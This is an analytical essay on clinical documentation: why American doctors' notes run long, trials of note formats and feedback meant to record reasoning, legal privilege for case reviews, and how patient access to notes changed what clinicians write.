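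Few physicians shortened their notes at first. *I had not time to make it shorter*, which covers 130,079 physicians between January and May 2021, found that 22,440 (17%) reduced the length of their notes, whether or not they also saved time. Some of them would have written shorter notes that spring anyway.

The Wisconsin clinics provide a small test of the template explanation. In July 2021 they introduced a new standard template, designed for the new rules. The 33 clinicians who used it most often shortened their notes by an average of 526 characters, or about 14%, after it was introduced. Those who never used it shortened theirs by 72. Clinicians chose whether to use the template, and the most frequent users had already cut 230 characters before it was introduced, so they may simply have wanted shorter notes. But the result suggests that clinicians had room to cut without any change in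 malpractice law.

Confusion probably played a part too. Megan Adamson, a family physician who spoke at the same event as Apathy, presented a survey of 407 family doctors. Only 39% thought the new rules had reduced their burden. Unclear guidance was the most common barrier to using the rules, mentioned by 45%. Doctors who aren't sure what an auditor will accept have good reason to keep the old text.

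None of the studies in the table has a comparison group of clinics that kept the old rules, and all cover part of the Covid pandemic. Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022) summarises an American Medical Association editorial, which objects that Apathy's study can't show why the notes stayed long and that length and writing time are imperfect measures of the burden on doctors. Both points are fair, though the association helped to design the reform and had an interest in its success.

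The second objection matters more for recorded reasoning. A note could stay the same length even if the physician replaced ten normal findings with a paragraph of reasoning. The one hint of this comes from *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 87 primary care physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, about a year after the reform.

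| Part of the note | Less time and effort | No change | More time and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom review | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| History and examination | 41% | 56% | 2% |
| Assessment and plan | 5% | 68% | 27% |

The physicians also rated their reasons for writing notes on a scale from 1 (mainly billing) to 10 (mainly patient care). Among the 56 who answered both before and after the reform, the average rose from 5.7 to 6.3, a barely statistically significant difference.

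These answers suggest that physicians spent less effort on stock findings and a little more on judgment, as the reformers wanted. But in the software's logs, physicians who said they spent less effort had not reduced their writing time any more than the others had. The American Medical Association paid for the study and employed some of its authors. The university had also trained its physicians in the new rules, so clinics that didn't may have seen less change.

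I would be cautious about the 27% for another reason.

Maisel and colleagues used the assessment and plan as a comparison, assuming the reform didn't affect it. But the payment level now depends largely on the complexity of the doctor's decision, which the doctor records in that section. Kleinschmidt and Twedt sum up the new rules for clinicians on one slide as "Show your work". Some of the extra effort may therefore still be writing for the payer, in a different part of the note. That could still help a colleague, as long as the reasons recorded are the doctor's real ones.

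### American notes and other countries' notes

*U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* (White, 2018) describes the findings of three physicians who had helped to launch record software in American and foreign hospitals. They noticed that doctors in places like Australia and Singapore were excited about the software, while American doctors were dismissive. In data from Epic, they found that American notes were on average four times as long as those in other countries. They blamed the material that American doctors add for compliance and reimbursement.

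The gap outlasted the payment reform. In February 2022, the average note was 5,070 characters long among Epic's American customers and 1,800 among its customers elsewhere, a ratio of 2.8, according to figures that Kleinschmidt and Twedt present. The earlier comparison, which gave a ratio of four, may not cover the same clinics or kinds of note, so the lower ratio is not evidence of progress.

Both groups use the same vendor's software, so the software alone can't explain the difference, although hospitals configure it differently. But the comparison does little to separate the effect of payment from that of liability. The United States had unusual billing rules, and it also has an unusual malpractice system, in which many doctors buy their own insurance. Either could explain why American notes are long, and so could differences in patients, the length of visits or what hospitals expect of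 their staff.

The interviews are weak evidence against liability as the main cause. Clinicians in Britain, Denmark and New Zealand also say that fear of some kind makes them write more, yet their notes are apparently shorter than American ones. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had measured fear and note length in the same clinics.

### Liability on its own

None of these studies isolates the effect of liability on the reasoning that doctors record. The interviews and surveys cover fear but don't examine the notes. The studies of the 2021 reform measure notes, but that reform changed the payment rules. The insurers' figures come only from cases in which a patient has already made a claim.

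Changes in the law would offer a better test. Suppose one American state capped malpractice damages and a neighbouring state didn't, while both kept the same payment rules and software. Researchers could collect notes from both states from before and after the change, remove the dates and places, and have doctors score the reasoning with a rubric such as CRANAPL. If notes in the first state became shorter or more clearly reasoned relative to those in the second, reduced liability would be a plausible cause.

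Lorenc and colleagues cite a review of studies on laws that limit malpractice claims. About half the studies found that these laws reduced healthcare spending, and half found no significant effect. But spending is a measure of defensive medicine and doesn't show whether documentation changed, since a doctor could stop ordering unnecessary scans and still write notes from the same template.

A cap might also be too weak a test. If the fear is as diffuse as the interviews suggest, many doctors won't feel safer because a legislature has reduced the largest awards, and some won't know that it has. A null result would then show that the cap made little difference to notes, but not how doctors would write if they believed that nobody could use the record against them.

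So far, the evidence suggests that liability explains some kinds of text better than others. Payment rules better explain the long lists of normal findings in American notes, because they rewarded those lists directly, and templates can explain why the lists survived the reform. Liability more naturally explains hedging and missing disagreements, which no billing rule ever rewarded. These faults do the most damage to a record of someone's reasoning, but the direct evidence on them here comes from only six sonographers.

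## Note formats and feedback meant to bring out reasoning

A hospital can't change malpractice law, but it can change its note format and how it trains the people who write notes. Doctors were trying this long before electronic records. Most researchers who studied the results measured the notes' length, readers' ratings, or whether every heading was filled in. These measures are useful, but a tidy note can still leave out the reasons the doctor acted on.

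### Weed's problem-oriented record

Lawrence Weed set out a new kind of medical record in a two-part article in 1968. In 1971 he argued for it to doctors at Emory University, using a chart he had taken from their clinic that morning. HIStalk's *Larry Weed Internal Medicine Grand Rounds Transcript* (2022) reproduces the talk. In the chart Weed found a phenobarbital addiction, a normal brain scan with no stated purpose, a stroke, an anxiety disorder, hip X-rays, and a run of blood tests that neither a stroke nor anxiety would explain. He thought the woman had at least ten problems. If the order sheet listed penicillin, he said, he couldn't tell whether it was for her urine, her lungs or her ear.

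Weed blamed the way hospitals filed records. They kept all laboratory results together and all X-rays together, so a picture of an ear sat next to a picture of a hip. He wanted doctors to attach every finding and action to a named problem instead. This table applies his rules to the invented case of the woman with the sore calf.

| Part of the record | Weed's rule | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
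| Database | Collect the same defined set of answers, findings and tests from every comparable patient | The full set, including the contraceptive pill |
| Problem list | Number each problem and state only what is certain | "1. Pain in left calf" |
| Plan | For each problem, say what to find out, how to treat it and what to tell the patient | "1. Rule out clot: blood test, scan if raised. Rest, paracetamol. Told to return if leg swells." |
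| Progress note | Use the same number, and go through symptoms, findings, interpretation and next step | "1. Less pain. Test normal. Strain. No scan." |

The rule about certainty was the strangest to doctors, who were used to listing their "impressions". Weed objected that a reader can't interpret an impression without its author there to explain it. An intern who could say only that a heart tracing looked funny should write that down, because a colleague would then ask what was funny about it. If the intern wrote "rule out diabetes" and the test came back normal, the team might send the patient home without finding the cause of the symptom that had prompted the test. Doctors were supposed to record suspicions in the plan, next to the test that would confirm or rule them out.

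Weed also cared about when doctors wrote things down. He wanted them to decide before a test which result would change their minds, and he dismissed a week of progress notes written on a Sunday morning as "fiction". Wise quotes Weed's earlier hope that the record would put the student "through the labor of organizing his thoughts". If doctors organized their thoughts this way before they acted, their notes would have a good chance of being faithful to their reasoning.

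The database fits less well with that aim. In Weed's account, staff who weren't doctors could take vital signs and answers to 32 questions in about ten minutes, and this showed that doctors had been missing an average of 5.2 problems per patient. That is a strong argument for asking every patient a broad set of questions. But Froom (1977) reports in *An Integrated Medical Record and Data System for Primary Care* that one group's version of the database ran to 17 pages for each hospital patient, and wonders whether the extra pages would make the pertinent information harder to retrieve. A question put to every patient also doesn't show what the doctor suspected, so the doctor has to record all of that in the plan.

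### How the method spread, and what its critics said

Medical schools took up the new record quickly. Froom counts more than 250 publications in the first five years, with only two notable dissents, and reports that 82% of medical schools were teaching the method by 1972. (Altman, Lin and Earnest (2023), in *Problem-oriented documentation*, give 73% by 1973, apparently from the same survey.) The Veterans Administration made it compulsory in its hospitals. Other hospitals were slower, and in a 1973 survey only 15% had even one department that had switched completely.

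Nobody had shown that Weed's format worked. Froom found two comparisons with traditional records, and neither favoured it. The first examined how doctors in a single hospital identified and treated anaemia before and after the change, and found no appreciable difference. Supporters replied, reasonably, that four months was too short for the hospital to have adopted the whole system. In the second, reviewers answered ten factual questions from records in each format, and were no faster or more accurate with Weed's. The questions only tested looking up facts, so a reviewer could answer all ten without learning why the doctor had done anything.

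Stephen Goldfinger, one of the two dissenters, called his 1973 critique the work of a believer. Schwartz and Schreiner quote it at length in *Remembering the Classics*. Goldfinger doubted that even a perfectly organised record would faithfully show the ambiguous clues from an interview or the puzzling findings a doctor is tempted to forget. An auditor, he wrote, "must always go beyond the record to determine its magnitude of incompleteness". The researchers who later shadowed emergency physicians and filmed clinic visits went beyond the record in this way, and the gaps they found suggest he was right. J. Willis Hurst, who supported Weed, replied with two colleagues that the record, like a car, was built for a purpose. They said its purpose was audit, and that it would do little good if nobody used it to find and correct bad reasoning.

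Goldfinger and the other dissenter, Alvan Feinstein, also complained that the method separated problems from the patient as a whole. Suppose the woman with the sore calf is also short of breath. A doctor who files "1. calf pain" and "2. breathlessness" and writes a sensible plan for each may treat a strain and a chest infection, when a single clot that has travelled to the lungs explains both. Weed told doctors to look back at the whole list before acting, but the format doesn't make them do it. A handout from the Stritch School of Medicine defends the method but acknowledges that many physicians find it inhibits synthesis and makes notes long. Dunea (2015) calls the system well intentioned but "complex and impractical".

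The problem list is the part that survived best. *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* cites a study in which practitioners who listed a diagnosed problem were more likely to follow it up. The list may have reminded them, or they may have listed the problems they already meant to pursue. American doctors later had to keep a coded list for at least 80% of their patients to earn incentive payments, according to *Clinician attitudes toward and use of electronic problem lists*. Even when doctors keep a list, it may be poor. *Automation of a problem list using natural language processing* reports that handwritten lists at one large health system in Utah were usually incomplete and inaccurate, and often went unused. Schreiner, a physician, describes having "history of thyroid cancer" at the top of his own list for years after surgeons removed a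 benign lump in which the laboratory found microscopic cancers that never needed treatment.

Software may have solved the problem of how much effort it takes to document reasoning. Altman and colleagues built a screen for a Colorado health system that shows the patient's diagnoses in one column, the assessment and plan for the selected diagnosis in the next, and the relevant drugs, results and orders in a third. Primary care clinics had used the vendor's own problem-by-problem tool for fewer than 10% of their assessments and plans. By April 2022, clinicians were voluntarily using the new screen in 55% of primary care visits. The study measured use but did not examine the notes. The screen also has a button that copies the assessment and plan from the last visit, so reusing old reasoning is as easy as writing new reasoning.

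### Putting the assessment first

Doctors could turn straight to the assessment at the bottom of a paper note, but in an electronic note they may have to scroll past several screens of imported results to reach it. Some hospitals have therefore moved the assessment and plan from the end of the note to the start, before what the patient reported (the subjective part) and what the doctor found (the objective part). This format is called APSO, after the initials of its four parts.

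Lin and colleagues published the first well-known test in 2013. They had introduced the format at 13 University of Colorado clinics, eight of which made it compulsory. Within two months, every clinician at those eight and just over half at the other five had adopted it, according to Healthcare IT News' *Physicians rethinking the progress note*. In a follow-up survey, 83% of respondents said these notes were faster to write, and 81% said data was easier to find in them.

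*Successful Implementation of APSO Notes Across a Major Health System* (2017) describes a much larger test in the same organisation, with Lin again among the researchers. They checked nearly 2,000 notes from five hospitals and about 100 clinics, and surveyed the clinicians. According to the abstract, 94% of outpatient notes were in the new format, but this includes 9.5% that were too short for the order to matter. The new format was also the default, so its wide use partly reflects clinicians leaving the setting unchanged.

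The survey asked about reasoning, which is rare in this literature. Of those who replied, 67.7% found it easier to follow a colleague's clinical reasoning in the new format, and 76.3% found it faster to browse through several notes. But only 18% of clinicians replied. The researchers also acknowledge that the questions about writing offered no neutral answer, which probably raised the share of favourable replies to them.

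Readers thought they followed the reasoning better, but nobody tested whether they did. Moving a paragraph to the top doesn't add anything to it. If the doctor wrote "calf pain, blood test today", a colleague will find those words sooner but still not know how worried the doctor was. *Successful Implementation of APSO Notes Across a Major Health System* also mentions a possible drawback, the hypothesis that note writers may import even more data once it no longer gets in the reader's way. Nobody there counted the imported text, so this remains a guess, but a hospital should check it before calling the change a success.

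### Lean templates with training

A lean template avoids bloat by having the software insert little or no data. The author has to type in whichever findings matter, so a reader can again infer something from the author's choice.

Frayha summarises two tests. Kahn and colleagues (2018) gave medical interns a streamlined template for daily notes. The interns finished their notes earlier, and raters had a favourable impression of the quality. McRae and colleagues (2023) gave medical students a teaching session and a short template. The students' notes were 35% shorter than a control group's and took less time to write, and raters found them significantly more up to date, accurate, organised and comprehensible.

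This is the best evidence for any of these practices, because it includes a control group and shows that notes can become a third shorter while readers like them more. But the students received the teaching and the template together, so either could explain the result. Grattan and colleagues suspect that both matter. In their intensive care unit, notes were longer and had more templated text on busy days, which seems to contradict Kahn's finding. They point out that Kahn's project combined a specially designed template with training in how to avoid importing large blocks of text, and their own unit had neither.

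An accuracy rating is also weak evidence that a note is accurate if the raters have no transcript, because they can only notice when the note contradicts itself or the rest of the chart. The generous scores for notes on the filmed primary care visits showed this weakness.

Results outside student teaching vary widely. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* reports that notes on a general medicine service became 40% shorter when doctors used new templates, which three campuses adopted quickly. The project used length to measure readability, but length measures tidiness, since deleting the assessment would also have shortened the notes.

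*Less Is More*, by Fish and Nguyen, reports a far smaller effect at a large teaching hospital in New York. In 2025 the hospital introduced a teaching session for interns and a template that emphasised current priorities and dropped unnecessary imported data. The table compares notes from July to September 2025 with notes from the same months of 2024. The first two rows are the reported averages, and the other two are calculated by multiplying them.

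| | 2024 (894 notes) | 2025 (1,449 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6,718 characters | 6,515 characters |
| Copied forward | 49% | 45% |
| Copied text | about 3,290 characters | about 2,930 characters |
| All other text | about 3,430 characters | about 3,580 characters |

The notes shrank by only 3%. Copied text fell by about a tenth and other text grew slightly, which could mean that interns were typing more of their own thoughts or that the software was filling in something new. Fish and Nguyen measured length and copying, so we can't tell which. Even when a template stops the software from importing last night's blood results, a tired intern can still paste in yesterday's assessment. That may be why this project achieved much less than the one with students, who usually look after fewer patients.

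Better notes aren't always shorter, either. In *The Impact of Structured and Standardized Documentation on Documentation Quality*, a study of outpatient notes at several centres, structured notes scored 20% higher for quality but were significantly longer. Eight of the 11 elements improved significantly, but the plan of care, where a doctor would explain what to do next, did not.

### Feedback on written reasoning

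Doctors seldom find out whether anyone could follow their notes. A supervisor who reads a trainee's assessment is usually trying to treat the patient, and may have neither the time nor an agreed standard for commenting on the writing. Software that scores written reasoning could give that feedback cheaply.

Schaye, Kudlowitz and colleagues, in *Increasing Feedback on Residents' Clinical Reasoning Documentation Using Machine Learning*, offered 12 residents automated feedback on their admission notes during a two-week block of night shifts. A program labelled each note as high or low quality, and a dashboard showed residents their results. An introductory email explained what good written reasoning looks like. About 70% of the residents opened the dashboard at least once, but the quality of the notes did not improve significantly overall.

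Residents who looked at the dashboard more often tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.70. With only 12 people, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.9. The keenest residents may also have both checked their scores and worked on their notes, so the dashboard may not explain their improvement. The pilot was too small and too short to show that feedback fails. The residents' main complaint, that the label didn't tell them what was wrong with a note, was more informative. Schaye and colleagues have since built a version for teachers, who can supply the details.

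Comments from a person can be much more specific. *Improving Medical Student Surgery Notes Through Near-Peer Targeted Education* collects remarks that slightly more senior trainees made on students' notes. One reviewer told a student that parts of the plan added length without adding information. Another noticed that a student had recorded a normal breast exam for a patient who had had a double mastectomy. The reviewer caught this error by comparing one part of the chart with another, which a program that scores only the wording of an assessment would not do.

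Hospitals have had larger gains when they combined feedback with a fixed format. In a newborn intensive care unit, a standard template and repeated rounds of audit and feedback raised compliance with seven key points from 35% to 81%, according to *Standardized Neonatal ICU Progress Note Template and Feedback System*. *Assessment and Standardization of Follow-Up Notes Among Healthcare Providers* describes a similar project at a Sudanese hospital in 2025. Before it began, every note the auditors reviewed contained findings and a plan, but few contained an explicit assessment, which is the step between the findings and the plan. A new format, teaching and feedback greatly increased the number of notes with an assessment.

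That is progress, because a reader can't recover reasoning that nobody wrote down. But the auditors checked whether an assessment was there, and a doctor who learns this can satisfy them with a single line.

Grattan and colleagues suggest giving doctors figures on their own habits, such as the share of each note that they copied. These figures would be easy to provide because the software already records them. But a doctor could game the measure by retyping yesterday's assessment word for word, which would bring the copied share down to zero.

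### Reasons for orders

Weed told his audience in Atlanta that nobody should be able to write an order "without coupling it with a problem". He was thinking partly of nurses, who gave penicillin without knowing what it was for and so couldn't notice when one doctor treated an infection differently from another. Once they knew the goal of the treatment, he said, they could see whether the doctor had achieved it.

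James Cimino, a physician who studies medical software, has proposed going further and having electronic records capture the "why" of each order. Doctors would enter their reasons when ordering a test, so hindsight about the result couldn't influence what they write.

Linking an order to a problem is fairly easy, and Altman and colleagues' software already prints each diagnosis with its orders beneath it. But the link shows very little of the doctor's reasoning. A doctor who feared a clot and one whose clinic tests every sore calf could both write "Clotting test: calf pain". To show the reasoning, the doctor would have to write something like "strain more likely, but the pill raises the risk", and few doctors will do that thirty times a day. If the software requires a reason, they may pick whatever lets them continue, as the intensive-care clinicians did when they dismissed accurate drug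 warnings as inaccurate. A hospital could reduce that risk by asking only about orders that are unusual, dangerous or contrary to a guideline.

### Source tags and addenda

A source tag shows who first wrote a passage and when. If Friday's note includes Monday's assessment, the reader can see that it is four days old and whether another doctor wrote it. Epic's software already tracks the origin of text, but Grattan and colleagues warn that if one doctor writes a sentence, a second copies it and a third copies it again, the software may credit the second doctor. An investigator who wanted to know why somebody had stopped a drug would then question the wrong person.

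Even a correct tag doesn't show whether the doctor reconsidered the passage before reusing it. The note could let the doctor mark a copied passage as checked today, though a busy resident could tick that box without reading the passage.

Addenda also protect the record, because the author leaves the original text alone and adds later thoughts separately, with the time. Goldfinger asked for something similar in 1973, a way to cross out misleading entries so that they would stop distracting readers. Weed's problem list worked on the same principle. A doctor who had listed "abdominal pain" and then found an ulcer would mark the pain as resolved and add the ulcer with its own date, so that readers could see what the doctor first knew and when that changed.

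An addendum is of little use to colleagues who have already read the note. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* reports that clinicians signed 29% of daily notes after 4 p.m., some as late as 10 p.m., and that nobody else could see a note until its author had signed it. Physicians and other prescribers read notes more when the notes appeared before noon, so few of the people making decisions may read a correction that arrives in the evening. The signing time is also a poor guide to when the author did the thinking, because a resident may have written half the note at 9 a.m. and the rest after the scan came back. Time stamps on each passage would show which parts the resident wrote before seeing the scan.

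### Bans on copying

The simplest remedy for copied text is to ban copying. Grattan and colleagues report that bans have reduced hospital readmissions but have not produced a lasting drop in copying. Cheng and colleagues (2022), whom they cite, describe restricted use of copying and claim in their title only that it "potentially improves" quality. Readmissions depend on many things besides notes, so a fall in them doesn't show that anyone's reasoning became easier to recover.

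Grattan and colleagues don't explain in detail why the bans failed to last, but they say that clinicians know copying introduces errors, think the benefits outweigh them, and are reluctant to give it up. Part of this reluctance is practical, since a doctor who can't paste an earlier explanation that still matters must retype it, shorten it or leave it out. A ban doesn't remove the need to carry such explanations forward, so doctors have good reason to look for a way around it.

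### Which practices have the best evidence

This table ranks the practices by how strong the evidence is that they improve something, whatever that something is.

| Practice | Best evidence | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lean templates with training | Comparison with a control group of students; uneven results on hospital wards | Length and rated quality |
| Fixed formats with repeated feedback | Large gains in before-and-after audits | Whether required items were present |
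| Assessment first | Surveys and note counts, mostly from one health system | Use, and readers' opinions |
| Bans on copying | Fewer readmissions, but copying returned | Patients' outcomes |
| Problem-oriented record | Two early comparisons, neither in its favour | Care of anaemia; speed and accuracy of looking up facts |
| Feedback alone | Pilot with 12 residents, no significant gain | Software's rating of written reasoning |
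| Reasons for orders, source tags, addenda | Argument only | Nothing yet |

The middle of the ranking is debatable. Someone who cares mainly about patients might rank the bans higher, and Weed's supporters could fairly say that nobody ever tested his full system. The top and bottom are clearer, but they are discouraging for anyone who wants faithful records. The practices that shorten notes have the most evidence because length is easy to measure. Only the practices in the last row are designed to establish who gave a reason and when, and a hospital that wanted to know whether they work would have to run its own trial.

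## Who may read the record: protected case review and patient access

A hospital can also change who reads its records without changing their format. American lawmakers have closed some reviews of bad cases to the courts, hoping that doctors will admit more to a small audience. They have also opened ordinary notes to patients, who used to have to ask for copies.

### Case reviews behind closed doors

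At a morbidity and mortality conference, doctors discuss what went wrong in cases that ended badly. *The Impact of Anonymity in Emergency Medicine Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* traces the idea to Ernest Codman at the turn of the twentieth century. The body that accredits American residency programmes now requires such reviews. In *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies*, Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues (2015) asked the directors of 151 emergency medicine programmes about the main purpose of their conferences. The most common answer was discussing bad outcomes (35%), followed by finding faults in the system (31%) and finding errors in a doctor's thinking (17%).

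A doctor who explains her thinking at a morbidity and mortality conference may supply what the chart left out. But she has to do so in front of colleagues, whose opinion may worry her more than a lawyer's. *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference* says traditional conferences are often punitive and trial-like, and recommends renaming them. Most of the London surgeons surveyed for *Morbidity and mortality meetings to improve patient safety* said they were willing to discuss their own complications openly, though many also named things that inhibited them.

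A peer-review privilege lets a hospital withhold from a court the documents in which doctors assess each other's work. State laws have long differed on which documents the privilege covers, as Mitchell (2023) explains in *Practical Considerations Arising from the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act*, and the American Health Law Association's *Beyond Quality and Safety* describes most of these laws as limited in scope.

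The US *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* added a federal privilege that sets a minimum and leaves stronger state protections in place. Hospitals can choose to take part by working with a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and analyses reports of errors. The Act protects material that the hospital both prepares for and sends to that organisation, the organisation's analyses, and deliberations within the hospital's reporting system.

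Suppose the doctor in the invented case of the woman with the sore calf had sent her home with painkillers, and a week later a clot had travelled to her lungs and she had sued.

| Document | Can her lawyer normally obtain it? |
|---|---|
| The note from the clinic visit | Yes |
| The bill for the visit | Yes |
| The doctor's account of her reasoning, written for the patient safety organisation and sent to it | No |
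| The analysis of the case inside the hospital's reporting system | No |

The privilege also applies in disciplinary hearings. In a criminal case, a judge can lift it, but only after checking in private that the material contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also forbids employers from punishing staff for reporting in good faith.

The clinic note remains accessible because Congress excluded medical records, billing information and all other original records from the protected category. Sending a copy to the organisation doesn't change that. Without this rule, a hospital could hide a damaging chart by reporting it, and the woman might have no other written account of what her doctor did. The Act also doesn't change hospitals' other record-keeping duties.

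### Whether protection brings candour

Health workers often say they would report more if they felt safe. In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, 59% of 211 staff said they worried about legal action, and 29% lacked confidence that their reports would stay confidential. Indonesian health leaders interviewed for *Factors contributing to under-reporting of patient safety incidents in Indonesia* partly blamed low reporting on the lack of guarantees against these risks.

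*Maternal and perinatal death surveillance and response*, a review of interview studies from many countries, found that honest discussion of deaths depended on confidentiality and on keeping death reviews separate from blame and discipline. Several interviewees wanted national laws to keep the findings of death reviews out of lawsuits, but only South Africa had such a law.

Far fewer studies measure what people do. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* cites a hospital where incident reports rose by 33.6% with an anonymous, confidential electronic system. That rise is substantial, but the new software may also have made reporting easier. Nor does a count of reports measure candour, since the additional reports could all read "patient fell, no injury" and reveal nothing about anyone's judgment.

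HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a brief by the inspector general of the US health department, concludes that the federal programme has fallen short in helping hospitals learn from each other nationally. Earlier work by the same office found that hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of the events that harmed patients, although most of the sampled hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. In each year from 2010 to 2022, only 3 to 13 of these organisations sent data to the national database.

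This doesn't show that protection fails to produce candour, because hospitals define harm in different ways, and that alone could explain many of the missed events. HHS OIG also notes that little research exists on the programme's overall effect. Hospitals that take part seem to like the programme. CHPSO, a Californian patient safety organisation with an obvious interest, quotes a 2019 federal report in which 80% of participating hospitals said the feedback had helped prevent further events.

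The inspector general also found that legal uncertainty made some hospitals reluctant to share data. *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All* (Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville, 2024) argues that courts and litigants misunderstand the federal privilege. A doctor decides what to write years before a judge decides whether the privilege covers it. If she thinks the judge might get it wrong, she will write as though there were no privilege. So the programme's results are a poor test of what doctors would write if they felt completely safe.

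### The patient outside the door

The main objection to protected review is that it hides errors from the people they harmed. The woman with the clot can read her chart, but the hospital may know far more about why her doctor sent her home. The Act lets the hospital give her an analysis that identifies the staff involved if all of those providers agree, but she has no right to demand it. The inspector general also found that patient safety organisations and hospitals had not meaningfully involved patients and families, who might have noticed things the staff missed.

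Defenders of the privilege can reply that it covers the analysis, not the underlying facts. Her doctor can still tell her that nobody tested for a clot. *How does law and policy support providers of NHS healthcare in England* describes an English case in which the judge found that a doctor had a duty to tell the patient immediately about an error. A country could impose that duty and still protect the review.

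People who fear lawsuits may tell patients very little. Staff at 15 Israeli workshops described in *Disclosure following a medical error* agreed that patients should hear about errors, but legal concerns hindered disclosure. Protected review has a serious drawback if the protected discussion replaces the conversation with the patient. The privilege may be justified despite this if it produces explanations that would otherwise never exist, but the evidence that it does is mostly health workers' self-reports.

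### Notes opened to patients

Patient access began in 2010 as an experiment in which three American health systems let 20,000 patients read their doctors' notes online. By early 2020, more than 44 million patients had such access, according to *The Views and Experiences of Clinicians Sharing Medical Record Notes With Patients* (DesRoches, Leveille and colleagues, 2020). A federal rule that took effect on April 5, 2021 made it compulsory, with narrow exceptions. At the hospital studied in the paper *The 21st Century Cures Act*, the number of inpatient notes shared rose from 708 in March to 18,304 in April. Patients viewed only 1,126 notes that April, about one for every sixteen shared. But doctors can't tell in advance which notes a patient will open, so they have to write every note as if the patient will read it.

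In 2018, DesRoches and colleagues surveyed clinicians at the three pioneering health systems. The table shows the share of physicians who said patient access had changed how they wrote about each subject.

| Subject | Physicians who changed it |
|---|---|
| Language that could sound critical of the patient | 58% |
| Sensitive clinical, mental health or social information | 49% |
| Terms such as "noncompliant" or "patient denies" | 41% |
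| The patient's views and concerns | 30% |
| The list of possible diagnoses | 23% |
| Encouraging language | 22% |
| Jargon and abbreviations | 18% |

Most of these changes concern politeness. The 23% figure is the one that matters for recorded reasoning, but it is ambiguous because physicians who explained the possible diagnoses more fully would have given the same answer as those who stopped listing them. More worryingly, 22% of physicians thought their notes had become less valuable to other clinicians, while 3% thought they had become more valuable. Only 27% of invited clinicians responded.

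Other surveys asked about candour directly. *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation* (Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies from several countries. In those studies, between 15% and 52% of clinicians said they had become less candid. Some left out tentative diagnoses, especially of serious illnesses, as well as worries and gut feelings that might have helped the next clinician. A few wrote more openly because they didn't want patients to complain that something was missing.

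In two studies that compared clinicians' fears about sharing notes with patients to their later experience, the fears were worse. More clinicians expected to become less honest than later said they had. This is a reason to give less weight to surveys of expectations such as *Anticipated Benefits and Concerns of Sharing Hospital Outpatient Visit Notes With Patients*, in which 56% of Dutch physicians were concerned about sharing the list of possible diagnoses.

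### What happened to the notes themselves

Only eight of the 42 studies examined notes, and their results were mixed. Two found that notes became longer. A third, by Holmgren and Apathy, found that note length rose by 27 characters, which could have been due to chance, and then gradually declined.

One of the two studies that found longer notes measured the assessment and plan separately. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider’s documentation change?* (Rahimian, Warner and colleagues, 2021) compared 143,888 notes and letters written by 60 cancer and blood specialists in Boston before and after November 2013, when their hospital opened notes to patients. The average follow-up note grew from 6,174 characters to 6,648. The assessment and plan grew from 1,435 to 1,597, or about two sentences, and follow-up notes became very slightly easier to read.

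So these doctors didn't strip down their assessments when patients gained access. But there was no comparison hospital, and outpatient notes in Oregon were growing by about 5% a year over roughly the same period, so the 8% growth in Boston may have had nothing to do with patient access. A doctor could also have added two sentences explaining the treatment in plain language while leaving out a doubt about the diagnosis. Blease, Torous and Hägglund (2020), in *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?*, warn that text-analysis software can't yet reliably detect such changes.

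For *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care*, a German team rated 876 psychiatric notes on 97 patients on a scale from 1 (feature absent) to 3 (present). After patients gained access, the score for demeaning language fell from 1.60 to 1.21, and the score for comprehensible language rose from 2.47 to 2.73. The score for language that acknowledged several viewpoints or some uncertainty also rose, from 1.13 to 1.34, which suggests that patient access did not simply drive doubt out of the notes.

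The interviews in the same study are less reassuring. Three of the ten clinicians deliberately left some things out, such as worries about a coming crisis. Five would write down a hypothesis only after discussing it with the patient. One psychologist said, "if I'm writing for colleagues, I would emphasize potential risks more."

Clinicians in the study first wrote their usual note in the clinic's internal system, then either copied it into the patient portal or rewrote it for patients. The "before" notes came from the internal system and the "after" notes from the portal, so part of the difference may come from comparing notes for colleagues with versions for patients. The study can't show whether the internal notes changed at all.

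### What patients gain

Patients are overwhelmingly positive about reading their notes. According to Blease and colleagues, they say it helps them understand why they need a treatment, remember the plan and take their medicines. In a survey of more than 22,000 American patients, only 3% to 5% said the notes had made them very confused or more anxious. In another survey, 98% of cancer patients thought access was a good idea and 56% said it helped them prepare for visits.

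One in ten patients in a study cited by *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* had felt judged or offended by a note.

Patients, unlike insurers and regulators, can also compare the note with what they remember of the visit. *Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Records and Information Practices in Mental Health Care Contexts* cites a Swedish survey in which about half of the mental health patients had found an error in their record and a third had found something missing. Some of these will be disagreements rather than errors. Still, in the filmed visits to Veterans Affairs clinics, notes often omitted what patients brought up. Patients are well placed to notice such omissions, though they can't check the doctor's private reasons.

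Patient access may also limit the influence of other readers, because it is harder for staff to exaggerate an illness in notes the patient will read. A German psychiatrist interviewed for *Psychiatrists’ perceptions of conditions and consequences* said that insurers and senior doctors encouraged staff to make patients look sicker on paper than they were, to avoid losing payment.

### Accountability, learning and the empty chart

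A fall in hospital shows why one record may not serve every reader. Medicare collects data on falls so that it can adjust what it pays each hospital. One patient safety organisation told the inspector general that these data were of little use to it, because preventing falls takes different information. Medicare can manage with a count of falls. Somebody trying to prevent the next one wants to know that the nurse heard the alarm, thought it was the faulty one in the next room, and finished what she was doing. (The nurse is invented.)

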